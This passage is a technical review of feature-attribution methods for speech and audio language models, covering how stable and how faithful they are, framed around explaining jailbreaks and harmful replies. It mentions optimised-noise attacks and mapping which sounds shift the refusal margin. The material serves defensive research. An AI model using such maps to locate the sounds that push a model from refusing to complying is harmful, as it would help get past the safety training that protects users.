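The optimiser usually needs gradients, and it can exploit quirks of the model, much as an attacker's optimised noise does. For example, a scattered pattern of tiny deletions might change the reply without matching anything meaningful in the sound. Many versions therefore penalise masks that vary sharply between neighbouring cells.

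*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) reports that FreqRISE, which makes frequency maps by averaging over random masks, needs many samples and often gives noisy results. FLEXtime avoids both problems by learning a mask over frequency bands. But it assumes the signal's properties stay the same over time, so its mask covers only frequency and can't show when a sound mattered.

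| Method | Score for a | Score for b | Sum | Computation for d parts | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 forward and 1 backward run | Weights |
| Occlusion | 5 | 4 | 9 | d + 1 runs | Output |
| Shapley values | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2^d runs, or about d per sampled order | Output |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 2 | 5 | 20 to 300 forward and backward runs | Weights |
| LIME, weight halved per missing word | 3.67 | 2.67 | 6.33 | 1 run per random mask | Output |
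| Learned mask | Removed | Kept | None | 1 optimisation per recording | Usually weights |

### Moving the scores onto a spectrogram

Qwen2-Audio takes a mel spectrogram as input, so each gradient score corresponds to a time and a frequency. Other speech models, such as the encoder wav2vec 2.0, take the raw waveform. Their gradients give one score per sample, or 16,000 per second of audio, with no information about frequency.

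A recording of two samples, x₁ and x₂, shows how to recover that information. Suppose the score is x₁ − x₂. The gradients are 1 and −1, which are equal in size, so neither sample stands out. The same recording can be written as two frequency components: y₀ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, the part the samples share, and y₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, the part that alternates. The score equals √2 · y₁, so the gradients are 0 for y₀ and √2 for y₁, and the score depends only on the alternating component.

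Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues turned this change of coordinates into a general method in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023). They place a transform T and its inverse in front of the model, giving f(T⁻¹(T(x))). The two steps cancel, so the output doesn't change and the model needs no retraining. A researcher can then compute scores for T(x). If T is the short-time Fourier transform, the scores form a map over time and frequency.

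They combined this with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output score and works backwards, splitting each unit's share among the units below it in proportion to what each contributed. They tested it on a classifier that labelled voices as male or female from the waveform. Across time, the scores were spread fairly evenly over the loud parts of the recording, which didn't help explain the label. Across frequencies, they were concentrated at 180 to 200 Hz, a typical pitch range for female voices, and at the overtones of that range.

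The idea works with other attribution methods. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) computed Integrated Gradients in the frequency domain and showed that this is equivalent to using an inspection layer. *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification* (2023) used the same loop to obtain time-frequency maps from a classifier that takes waveforms. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, placed an inverse transform before wav2vec 2.0 and set the step between windows to 20 milliseconds to match the model's frames. When they masked the waveform directly, the shortest segment they could practically score was 10 milliseconds.

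The inverse transform must restore the recording exactly, or the conversion adds noise that can interfere with the explanation. *Time is Not Enough* (2024) lists the conditions for a common bell-shaped window: neighbouring windows must overlap by half, both transforms must use the same window, and the inverse must receive the phase as well as the energy. Vielhaben and colleagues rescale the result by the sum of the windows, which requires only that this sum is never zero.

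Even with exact reconstruction, setting a cell to zero and converting the result back to a waveform doesn't remove all of the cell's energy, because neighbouring windows overlap and put some of it back. In Qwen2-Audio's transform, for example, neighbouring windows share 15 milliseconds of sound.

### Words and tone of voice

Occluding one word at a time was one of the first methods to produce attribution maps of speech that a non-specialist could read. In *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (2023), Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues used a speech recogniser to find where each word started and ended, set one word's samples to zero, and measured the drop in the probability of the model's answer. They tested classifiers that chose from fixed lists of commands or emotions.

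For the command "Turn up the bedroom heat", the model had to identify an action, an object and a location.

| Answer | Turn | up | the | bedroom | heat | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 | 1.215 |
| Object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 | 0.564 |
| Location: bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 | 1.415 |

In each row, the word a person would expect has the highest score. But two of the sums are greater than 1, which is more than the whole probability of the answer. This is the double counting from the toy example, and it suggests the model used some words in combination. "Heat", for instance, scores 0.323 for the location although it doesn't name one.

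The team also edited the pitch, speed, background noise and reverberation of the whole recording. The score for each property is the original probability minus the average probability over several edited versions. Changing the pitch lowered the probabilities for this command by at most 0.02, while adding noise lowered them by 0.54 for the action, 0.86 for the object and 0.97 for the location.

The noise score is harder to interpret than the pitch score because adding noise doesn't remove anything from the recording. The score measures how easily noise disrupts the answer. If added noise stopped a harmful reply, this would show that the reply was fragile, but not which sound caused it.

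### SPES

SPES, Fucci and colleagues' method for speech recognition and translation, divides a spectrogram into patches of similar energy and scores each patch separately for every token the model generates. An image-processing algorithm draws the patches at three levels of detail, with 400, 500 and 600 patches per second of audio. On 80-channel spectrograms, a patch contains between 13 and 20 cells on average. For recognition, the number of patches stops growing at 7.5 seconds, so the patches in a 30-second recording are four times as large as those in a 7.5-second one.

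SPES then masks each patch with a probability of one half, runs the model, and repeats this 20,000 times with different random masks. For each run it computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, r = Σ P log(P/P′), summed over the whole vocabulary. Here P is the probability of each possible next token with the original audio, and P′ is its probability with the masked audio. A cell's score is the average of r over the runs in which the cell was masked.

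Applying the same averaging to the toy example, with the drop in f in place of r, gives 5 for a and 4.5 for b. A third word with no effect would get 3.5, because other words are often missing at the same time. The raw scores are therefore meaningful only relative to one another, so SPES subtracts each map's average score and divides by the spread of the map's scores.

SPES also scores the words the model has already written, using another 2,000 random masks. It standardises the audio and text maps separately, then puts both on a scale from 0 to 1, which the SPES paper presents as showing their relative importance. Standardising them separately makes the two maps harder to compare. A high peak in the audio map means that one patch stands out from the rest of the audio, even if the audio as a whole had much less effect than the text.

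The maps follow the acoustics of speech. Fucci and colleagues compared the maps for "so" and "no". The scores for "so" were high above 4,000 Hz, where the hiss of an "s" has much of its energy, while those for "no" peaked near 300 Hz, where the murmur of an "n" is concentrated. Punctuation marks had scattered audio maps, as expected for tokens that have no sound. In the maps that score earlier words, "What" often scored highest for the question mark.

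Measuring the whole distribution works well for transcription, where the model chooses among thousands of tokens, and it gave more faithful maps than measuring one token's probability. It works less well for refusals because it ignores the direction of a change. To study a harmful reply, a researcher could keep the patches and random masks but replace r with the signed change in the refusal margin.

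### Masks that people can listen to

A coloured spectrogram is hard to interpret even for people who work with sound. In *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (2024), Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan introduced L-MAC, which returns the important part of a recording as audio. They trained a second network, the decoder, to read the internal vectors of a finished classifier and output a mask M over the spectrogram X. The training minimises

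λ_in · L(f(M ⊙ X), y) − λ_out · L(f((1 − M) ⊙ X), y) + R(M)

where ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication, y is the classifier's own answer, and L is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the classifier is confident of y. The sound inside the mask should preserve the answer and the sound outside it should not. The first term favours large masks and the second favours small ones, while R penalises masks that cover too much.

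L-MAC masks the spectrogram before its conversion to mel channels, because that conversion has no exact inverse. It converts the masked spectrogram back to a waveform using the phase of the original recording. Each classifier needs its own decoder, which takes time to train but then produces a mask in a single run.

Paissan and colleagues tested L-MAC on environmental sounds, such as those in a 50-class benchmark, so their results do not show whether it works on speech language models. Its output would still be useful for studying jailbreaks, because a person could hear whether the important part was a word, a change of voice or a faint hiss. However, an excerpt may sound clear and natural because of an optional training stage, which improves sound quality by pulling the masked sound towards the original recording. Stronger settings for this stage lowered most of the faithfulness scores.

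### Attention weights

Attention weights are tempting because the model computes them anyway. At each layer, several attention heads combine information from different positions in the input. A head compares a query vector q from the current position with a key vector k from each position it can read, and converts the results to weights that add up to 1:

weights = softmax(q · k / √d_k)

where d_k is the length of the vectors. The head then adds up another set of vectors, called values, in these proportions.

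Attention weights show how heavily a head weights each position, but a position's contribution to the head's output also depends on its value. If one position has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 10, the first contributes nothing and the second contributes 1. Attention is the only method here that the toy formula can't illustrate, because two networks could both compute 4ab + a and have different attention weights, whereas their gradients, occlusion scores and Shapley values would be the same.

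In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025), Papi, Fucci and colleagues compared attention weights with SPES maps. They used three models for speech recognition or translation, with 125, 474 and 878 million parameters. Each has an encoder for the audio and a decoder that writes the text. The decoder reads the encoder's vectors through cross-attention, a set of heads used only for that purpose. They reduced each SPES map to one score per time step by taking the highest score across frequencies, then calculated the correlation between these scores and the attention weights.

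In the smallest model, single heads had correlations between −0.02 and 0.52. Averaging the heads within a layer raised the correlation, which reached 0.588 in the last layer. Across all models, languages and tasks, the best averages had correlations between about 0.49 and 0.64.

Some of the mismatch arises because the encoder mixes information between time steps before the decoder reads it. To measure this effect, the team made a second set of maps by masking the encoder's output vectors instead of the spectrogram. The correlations for these maps were 0.03 to 0.18 higher, between 0.52 and 0.75.

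The "half" in the title comes from reading these correlations as percentages, so that attention "accounts for" 49–63% of the input's relevance. The usual measure of shared variation is the squared correlation, which gives only 24–40%. The comparison also treats SPES as correct, although SPES is itself an estimate.

A separate test removed the highest-scoring parts of the audio and measured how much the transcripts got worse. On a scale where higher is better, attention scored 41.2, the SPES maps reduced to the time dimension scored 52.9, and the full SPES maps scored 91.3. Most of the gap between attention and full SPES therefore comes from losing frequency information, which cross-attention weights don't cover.

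Attention is much faster to compute, however. Running the smallest model on the test set and saving its attention weights took about 2.5 minutes, while the SPES maps took about 27 hours. For the largest model, SPES took six to eight days. Qwen2-Audio has more than nine times as many parameters as that model, so 20,000 runs for each recording would require a lot of computation.

These results don't carry over directly to most of the models in jailbreak research. Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni have no separate cross-attention. They place the audio vectors in the prompt, and the language model processes them with the same self-attention heads as the text. Each head therefore splits its weight among the audio, the system instruction, any typed text and the reply so far. Information from the audio can also reach the reply indirectly. The marker that opens the assistant's turn comes after the audio,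 so its vector can pick up information from the request in early layers. Later layers may then attend to the marker and give the audio almost no weight, even when the reply depends on the audio.

In *Listening with Attention* (2026), Ranjan, Grover and colleagues try to correct some of these weaknesses with LEAF-X, which combines attention with other signals. They apply it to Whisper, which has cross-attention, and to Canary-Qwen-2.5B, a speech recogniser that, like Qwen2-Audio, feeds audio vectors to a language model. For Canary-Qwen, LEAF-X uses only the attention to the audio vectors.

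LEAF-X gives more weight to attention heads that focus on a few moments. For a head with attention weights a_t over T time steps, it computes the entropy H = −Σ a_t log a_t, which is high when attention is spread out, and sets the head's weight to (1 − H / log T)^(1/τ), where τ is an adjustable constant. With 75 audio vectors and τ = 1, a head that attends to only one vector gets a weight of 1, one that attends equally to five gets 0.63, and one that attends equally to all 75 gets 0.

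It then combines the layers by attention rollout, which follows indirect paths by multiplying the attention patterns of successive layers. It multiplies each attention weight by the size of the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to that weight, which reduces the influence of attention that has little effect on the output. An optional step switches off each layer's audio attention in turn and gives more weight to layers where this makes the token less likely. This step requires up to one extra run per layer for each token.

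Ranjan and colleagues report that LEAF-X scored better on faithfulness and stability than seven other methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, but they tested it only on transcription. Several of its design choices would cause difficulties with harmful replies. LEAF-X uses the size of the gradient but not its sign, so it can't separate sounds that make the model more likely to refuse from sounds that make it more likely to comply. Its scores for each token always add up to 1 across the audio, even if the token depended almost entirely on the text. Because it discounts attention heads that spread their weight evenly over the whole recording, it could also miss the influence of an accent or a tone of voice.

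## Does the same method give the same map twice?

LIME picks its masks at random, so two runs on the same recording can rank the sounds differently. A map can also change when someone adds faint noise to the recording, retrains the model or switches attribution methods. Only some of these changes show that a map is unreliable. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) separates three of the cases by keeping the input fixed and noting whether the model and the method stayed the same. The table adds the case in which the recording changes.

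| What changes | What stays the same | What a different map could mean |
|---|---|---|
| The method's random draws | Model, recording, method | The method used too few samples |
| The recording, slightly | Model, method | The model switched cues, or the map is fragile |
| The training seed | Recording, method, training data | The models use different cues, or the method exaggerates small differences between them |
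| The method | Model, recording | The methods measure different things |

A training seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

### Random draws

Gradients, occlusion and Integrated Gradients make no random choices, so repeating them on the same model and recording gives the same map. LIME, SPES and sampled Shapley values depend on random draws.

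Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, measured how much LIME's results vary between runs on a network that detects singing. They cut each 1.6-second excerpt into ten segments, ran LIME five times, and kept the three most influential segments from each run. If all five runs agreed, they would select only three distinct segments between them. The median over 400 excerpts fell to four only when each run used about 50,000 random masks. Ten segments allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different masks, so running each mask once would have removed the randomness with about a fiftieth of the computation. This is impossible for a three-second request, whose 75 encoder vectors allow 2⁷⁵ masks.

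Many researchers use far fewer masks. Captum, a common attribution library, uses 50 for LIME by default. Müller and colleagues trained 20 text classifiers on news items averaging 43 words. They then raised the number of masks until a further increase no longer halved the distance between repeated maps. Only one classifier had reached that point at 50 masks, but 19 had at 100.

Language models add their own randomness because the software usually samples each token. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out that Shapley values' guarantees assume the same input always gives the same output. If the attribution target is a judge's verdict on a sampled reply, even occlusion can give different maps on two runs. The refusal margin avoids this because it depends only on the logits.

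### Small changes to the recording

Ranjan and colleagues compared each recording's map before and after adding mild noise or shifting the recording slightly in time, in cases where the transcribed token stayed the same. On Canary-Qwen-2.5B, LIME scored 0.58 for stability, Integrated Gradients 0.62 and their own method, LEAF-X, 0.76. The team rescaled these scores, so they rank the methods but can't be read as correlations. The formula compares the two maps position by position. If a recording moves by 100 milliseconds, a correct map should move by the same amount, which would lower the stability score unless the maps were realigned first.

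In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on models that answer questions. They built ten-second scenes from environmental sounds, such as a dog barking and a door slamming, and asked five models, including Qwen2.5-Omni, yes-or-no questions about them. They masked half-second windows and used sampled Shapley values to explain the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", a difference similar to the refusal margin. For each map, they calculated the share of the total score that fell on the sound the question was about. Then they changed the background, the loudness or the overlap between sounds without changing the right answer.

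The share moved by 0.092 to 0.107 on average, depending on the model. That is about a third of the share itself, which averaged 0.259 to 0.306, though Morais and colleagues call the change small. Some of it may be sampling error, because each map used only four or five random orders of the 20 windows. The team computed each map once, and without repeat runs nobody can tell how much of the change came from the edit. The team acknowledges this problem and limits its claims to averages over thousands of questions.

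The models also changed their answers after 9.3% to 20.1% of these edits. In those cases, a map that stays the same probably leaves out whatever changed the answer.

### Agreement between methods

Two methods can disagree even if each gives the same result every time. In the earlier two-word example, occlusion gave the words scores of 5 and 4, while Shapley values gave them 3 and 2. Neither result was an error. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that most disagreement arises this way, because methods measure effects differently and use different baselines.

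The same method can give a different map when the baseline changes. Mishra and colleagues filled masked segments using five baselines, including zeros, the excerpt's average energy and random noise. LIME's top three segments overlapped little from one baseline to the next, even though the team used 70,000 masks to keep random variation low.

Agreement can mislead as well, as when gradients and occlusion both give zero to two words that can each produce the reply alone.

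### Nine trainings of one speech model

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, found that changing the training seed can change attention, gradient and LIME explanations. Shen and colleagues later tested this most directly for speech. They fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 with nine seeds on each of three tasks: identifying the speaker's gender, identifying which of 40 people was speaking, and intent classification, which means finding the action, object and location in a spoken command. They froze the model's first layers, which turn the waveform into vectors, so all nine versions worked from identical vectors.

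The team tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and occlusion. They applied each method to the waveform, a spectrogram and the vectors from the frozen layers, with silence as the baseline where the method needed one. For two versions i and j, their agreement measure is

agreement(i, j) = (1/N) Σ_n |T_i(n) ∩ T_j(n)| / |T_i(n)|

where N is the number of recordings and T_i(n) is the set of parts of recording n whose scores are in the top 20% for version i.

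Suppose a recording has 100 frames, so each version's top 20% contains 20 frames. If two versions' sets share 9 frames, their agreement is 9/20 = 0.45. If the scores were random, each frame in one set would have a 20% chance of being in the other, so the sets would share about 4 frames, for an agreement of about 0.20. Nine versions form 36 pairs, and the study reports the median and spread of agreement over those pairs.

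The nine versions gave almost the same classifications (Fleiss' κ was at least 0.983, where 1 means complete agreement), with accuracy between 99.0% and 99.9%. Their maps were much less alike. At the finest resolution, median agreement was below 0.6 for nearly every combination of method and input. Integrated Gradients generally had the highest agreement, but it was still below 0.5 on most tasks. Its one high result was about 0.7, for gender with the frozen layers' vectors, and even there agreement varied widely from pair to pair.

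LIME was barely above chance in most cases, possibly in part because Shen and colleagues used too few masks. They used Captum and do not state how many masks they ran. They masked the waveform in 10-millisecond pieces, so a three-second recording has 300 pieces, and 50 masks would be far too few to estimate a separate score for each.

Grouping the scores afterwards, either by summing them over 20-millisecond frames or by averaging them over words, did not help. Even with word averages, agreement on the intent tasks never exceeded 0.6. One objection to the measure is that it counts a miss when two versions mark the same sound one frame apart. Averaging over whole words should have removed most of these misses, so this result weakens that objection.

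Masking whole words raised agreement well above the level reached by averaging, but only for intent, and less for location than for action or object. In a five-word command, the top 20% is a single word, so two versions agree fully if they rank the same word first. Removing that word often removes the only information about the answer. This has a large effect, which averaging many small, noisy scores doesn't recover. For gender and speaker identity, no combination of method and input was consistently reliable.

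### Do equally accurate models use the same sounds?

Shen and colleagues interpret low agreement as a fault in the methods. They assume that versions with the same pre-trained weights and nearly the same accuracy use similar cues. If that assumption is wrong, the maps may differ because the versions use different cues.

Suppose two features of a voice, a and b, always occur together. One model computes 0.9a + 0.1b and another computes 0.1a + 0.9b. Both output 1 when the features are present and 0 when they are absent, so no accuracy test on real voices can distinguish them. A correct map ranks a first for one model and b first for the other, so a method that gave both models the same ranking would be wrong about at least one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) generalises this conflict to show that when features are correlated, no complete ranking can be both faithful and stable.

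Experiments on other kinds of data suggest that such differences are common. Müller and colleagues trained up to 100 small networks on each of four datasets, changing only the starting weights. The networks' outputs were nearly indistinguishable, but their maps were very diverse in most cases. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, varied one source of randomness at a time in groups of 100 networks. They used almost the same overlap measure as Shen and colleagues, and compared maps only where two networks gave the same answer. One of their datasets contains 617 acoustic measurements of people saying the names of letters. On this and the other non-image datasets, different starting weights generally gave the lowest overlap, while different data orders gave more similar maps. Apicella and colleagues caution that low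 overlap doesn't prove two networks work differently inside.

This result partly supports Shen and colleagues' assumption, because their nine versions started from the same pre-trained weights. But on recordings that at least one version got wrong, κ was only 0.356 for gender, so the versions did not handle difficult voices alike. However, that figure is based on a few dozen recordings at most, since there were 2,408 test recordings and accuracy was 99.9%.

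The intent results offer a better test. The nine versions mostly ranked the same words highest when the team masked whole words, which suggests they relied on the same words. They disagreed much more when the team averaged fine-grained scores over those words. Differences between the versions can't easily explain that gap, so the fine-grained methods probably caused the extra disagreement on intent. There is no such comparison for gender or speaker identity. A voice offers many redundant cues, so the versions may really have used different ones.

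How much this question matters to a defender depends on the task. Someone investigating a single deployed model has only one set of weights, and that model's map wouldn't be wrong just because a retrained version gave a different one. But if the developer releases an update, a filter designed from the old map might remove sounds that the new model doesn't use.

### What carries over to harmful replies

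No published study appears to have tested whether maps of harmful replies from speech language models are stable in any of these ways. Ranjan and colleagues studied transcription, and Morais and colleagues studied questions about environmental sounds. The predictions below are inferences, mostly from the work of Shen and colleagues on classifiers, which don't write replies.

Harm that comes from the words of a request resembles the intent task. If one word makes the request dangerous, masking whole words should give similar maps across retrained versions of a model. A request with signs of danger in several places is more like the location task, where Shen and colleagues suspect that redundant words lowered agreement. Even a stable ranking can mislead in that case. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tested text models on prompts with redundant content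 and found that attention and perturbation methods gave stable rankings but split a repeated cue's importance among its copies. Each copy could then look minor even if the cue as a whole was decisive.

Harm that depends on an accent or a tone of voice is closer to the gender and speaker tasks, because its cues run through the whole utterance. Maps of when the cause occurred would probably change from one training run to the next. The same may be true of added noise that lasts as long as the recording, though there is reason to expect better results for noise. Shen and colleagues scored only moments in time, and a map over frequency might be more stable. A researcher who has the clean recording can also score a few frequency bands of the noise instead of hundreds of frames, and a few large effects are easier to measure consistently.

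An attack that uses optimised noise may stop working when the recording is shifted by a few milliseconds, and a researcher would then be comparing a map for a harmful reply with a map for a refusal. The researcher would need to confirm that the reply stayed harmful before comparing the maps. If the method uses random masks, the researcher should also map the unchanged recording twice to measure how much the maps vary by chance.

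## Do the maps show what the model relied on?

A faithful map gives high scores to the parts of a recording that the model's output depends on. Stability doesn't establish faithfulness, because a method that always highlighted the loudest part would be perfectly stable without using the model. Researchers don't know in advance which parts the output depends on, so they can't check a map against a correct answer. Instead, they remove the highest-scoring parts, retrain the model on what is left, or scramble the model's weights and see whether the map changes.

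### Deletion and insertion curves

In a deletion test, the researcher ranks the parts of a recording by score, removes the top few per cent, reruns the model, and repeats until nothing is left. If the map is faithful, the output drops steeply at the start. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds the highest-scoring parts first, so the output should recover early if the map is faithful. Plotting the output at each step gives a curve for each test, and the area under the curve summarises the result as one number.

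The earlier two-word example, f(a, b) = 4ab + a, has only two possible rankings.

| Ranking | Output during deletion | Area | Output during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a first | 5, 0, 0 | 1.25 | 0, 1, 5 | 1.75 |
| b first | 5, 1, 0 | 1.75 | 0, 0, 5 | 1.25 |

Putting a first gives a better result on both tests, since a low deletion area and a high insertion area are good. The tests use only the order of the scores, so occlusion's 5 and 4 get the same result as the Shapley values' 3 and 2. A good curve therefore doesn't show that the sizes of the scores mean anything.

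Fucci and colleagues ran a deletion test on SPES, their method of masking random spectrogram patches. They removed the highest-scoring cells in steps of 5% and measured word error rate for transcription and BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text, for translation. Removing sound raises word error rate and lowers BLEU, so a larger area under the curve of scores is better for transcription and a smaller one is better for translation.

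| Method | Transcription (higher is better) | English to German (lower is better) | English to Spanish (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble Noise | 65.02 | 10.85 | 13.01 |
| Random masking of single cells | 71.39 | 8.79 | 9.03 |
| SPES | 92.54 | 2.34 | 2.45 |

Bubble Noise covers the recording with noise except in randomly placed bubbles. It is slow, so the team gave it 1,000 masks and the other methods 20,000, but SPES still scored better when it also had 1,000. SPES's transcription score corresponds to an average word error rate of about 93% over the whole range of deletions, so the transcripts must have become mostly wrong early in the deletion process.

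Both rival methods also use masking, and the comparison includes no ranking made without the model, such as one by loudness. Masking the loudest cells might damage transcripts badly too, because much of the information in speech lies in its strongest resonances. The team combined the maps for all the words into one map per sentence, since an early mistake in a transcript can change the words after it. The result therefore supports the sentence maps more directly than the map for any single token, but a researcher studying a harmful reply often wants the map for the first token.

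Ranjan and colleagues used deletion to test LEAF-X, their attention-based method. On Canary-Qwen-2.5B, it scored 0.48, where lower is better, against 0.75 for LIME, 0.68 for Integrated Gradients and 0.52 for SaCo, another attention-based method. They estimate the standard deviation of these scores at 0.03 to 0.08, so LEAF-X clearly beat LIME, but its lead over SaCo could be due to chance. On Whisper, LEAF-X led SaCo by 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.07. Ranjan and colleagues call their insertion and deletion curves "complementary proxy evidence" and don't treat them as proof that the marked sounds are enough to cause the output.

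Paissan and colleagues compared L-MAC, which trains a decoder to produce masks, with gradient methods on a classifier of environmental sounds mixed with noise.

| Test | L-MAC | GradCAM | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings where the marked sound alone raises confidence | 36.25% | 8.50% | 0.25% |
| Recordings where the marked sound alone gives the same answer | 42% | 33% | 13% |
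| Average drop in output when the marked sound is missing | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

GradCAM, which uses gradients at a network's last convolutional layer, does nearly as well as L-MAC on the removal test. L-MAC's biggest lead is in raising the classifier's confidence, which is close to what its decoder is trained to do. Even so, when the classifier is given only the sound that L-MAC keeps, its answer changes more than half the time.

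### Masked audio is unfamiliar audio

A deletion test assumes that the output changes because the model has lost information, but the output may also change because the masked input is unlike anything in the model's training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a constant colour, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%.

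The retrained classifier recovered 63 of the 76 points of accuracy that the first one lost, so most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there. The split is only approximate, because the new classifier may use details that the old one ignored.

The same problem would affect a deletion test on a harmful spoken request. If a researcher blanks out a third of the spectrogram and the harmful reply stops, the model may have failed to understand the request. Almost any ranking would then give a falling curve. Removing the same amount of sound at random, in pieces of the same shape, shows how steep the curve would be without a map. The researcher can also make the same cuts in a harmless request. If the model no longer answers that request properly, the cuts probably damaged its comprehension.

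Fucci and colleagues reduced the problem by filling the gaps with average energy, as in their models' training. The models had therefore trained on small gaps like these, but a deletion curve continues until the whole spectrogram is blank, which is far more damage than normal training includes. Before using the same fill on another speech language model, a researcher would need to know whether that model had trained with similar gaps.

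### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues based a test on retraining, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The researcher computes a map for every example in the training and test sets and replaces the highest-scoring parts with a constant, then trains a new model from scratch on the altered training set and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. If the maps marked useful information, the new model should do badly.

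Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and deliberately ranked the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell fairly quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained. On three sets of photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random rankings. Only two methods clearly did better, and both combine maps from several noisy copies of an image.

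A good ROAR score shows that the marked parts contained information about the right answer, but not that the original model used it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two features, where the label always equals the first and is unrelated to the second. One model uses the first feature, and another, useless model uses the second. Faithful maps mark a different feature for each model, and when the second feature is removed, a retrained model can still predict the label easily. A method that always marks the first feature ignores which model it is explaining, but it gets a better score because removing that feature always removes the information about the label.

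Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps. Blurring uses no information about the model, so it can't make a map more informative about it. It still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another simple filter improved it in 74. Much of the improvement comes from the shape of the removed regions. On one set of photographs, removing half of the pixels at random left the retrained model with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same total size left it with 28%. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had found that smoothing its own maps also improved their results. For the same reason, an audio method that marks solid blocks of time could score better than one that marks scattered cells.

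Gaps can also help the retrained model. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of missing pixels are extra cues. In speech, the length and frequency range of a gap might reveal which sound was removed.

ROAR is practical for small classifiers, but a full test of Qwen2-Audio would mean retraining 8.2 billion parameters for each attribution method and each amount of removed sound. Retraining could also change when the model refuses, so the researcher might not be testing the same safety behaviour that produced the harmful reply.

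### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether maps depend on the model. They computed a map, replaced the weights in the network's top layer with random numbers, and computed the map again. They continued down through the layers until the whole network was random. In a second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that stays the same in either test can't show what the model has learned.

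Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same maps even when every weight was random. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no training.

In the Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores changed so much that the correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero. The outline survives because the method multiplies the average slope by the difference between the input and the baseline, which gives bright pixels large scores even when the slopes are meaningless. With silence as the baseline, the same could happen to loud parts of a spectrogram, so a map could show clear formants without showing which sounds make the model more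 likely to refuse and which make it more likely to comply.

Passing this check is also weak evidence. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that maps of random noise pass easily, because two noise maps don't resemble each other. It also found that Guided Backpropagation, which does badly on this check, beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients in tests that covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output.

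One reason for the conflict is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers of a speech model discard a frequency band, no later layer can respond to it. A faithful map should give that band a score of zero both before and after randomisation, so some similarity between the two maps is correct. The training task also affects the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed on specially designed tasks.

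For harmful replies, a more relevant check would compare the refusal-margin maps of the deployed model and the same model before safety training. If the two maps were almost identical, they probably wouldn't show what safety training had changed.

### Hiding sounds to reverse a decision

The English sentence "I have become a student" doesn't reveal the speaker's gender, but an Italian translation has to use either "diventata" (feminine) or "diventato" (masculine). Conti and colleagues studied how models make this choice when they translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian. They examined between 309 and 453 words, depending on the model and the language, and made contrastive maps of the choice between the two forms.

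To test the maps, they hid between 1% and 20% of the spectrogram, starting with the highest-scoring parts, and checked whether the model switched gender. It switched in 37% to 47% of cases. They analysed only those cases, because those were the only ones where they had shown that the marked sounds affected the decision. In the model that chose the correct gender more often, the maps pointed to first-person pronouns such as "I". The maps also pointed to the first two formants more than to pitch, which researchers had commonly assumed was the main cue.

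This is strong evidence for the maps in the cases where the decision changed, and choosing between two forms of a word is more like choosing between refusing and complying than transcription is. But most decisions didn't change, even with up to a fifth of the spectrogram hidden. The maps may have been wrong in those cases, or the voice may have carried the same cue in too many places to hide them all. The decisions that changed are more likely to be ones that were already close and relied on cues in a small area, so the pronoun finding may not apply to the rest.

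Any damage that weakens the evidence from the voice could also switch a feminine form to a masculine one. When Conti and colleagues replaced the encoder's output with zeros, the part of the model that generates the text was strongly biased toward masculine forms. A switch from masculine to feminine is harder to explain this way. Hiding equally large random areas would help separate the effect of the marked sounds from that of general damage.

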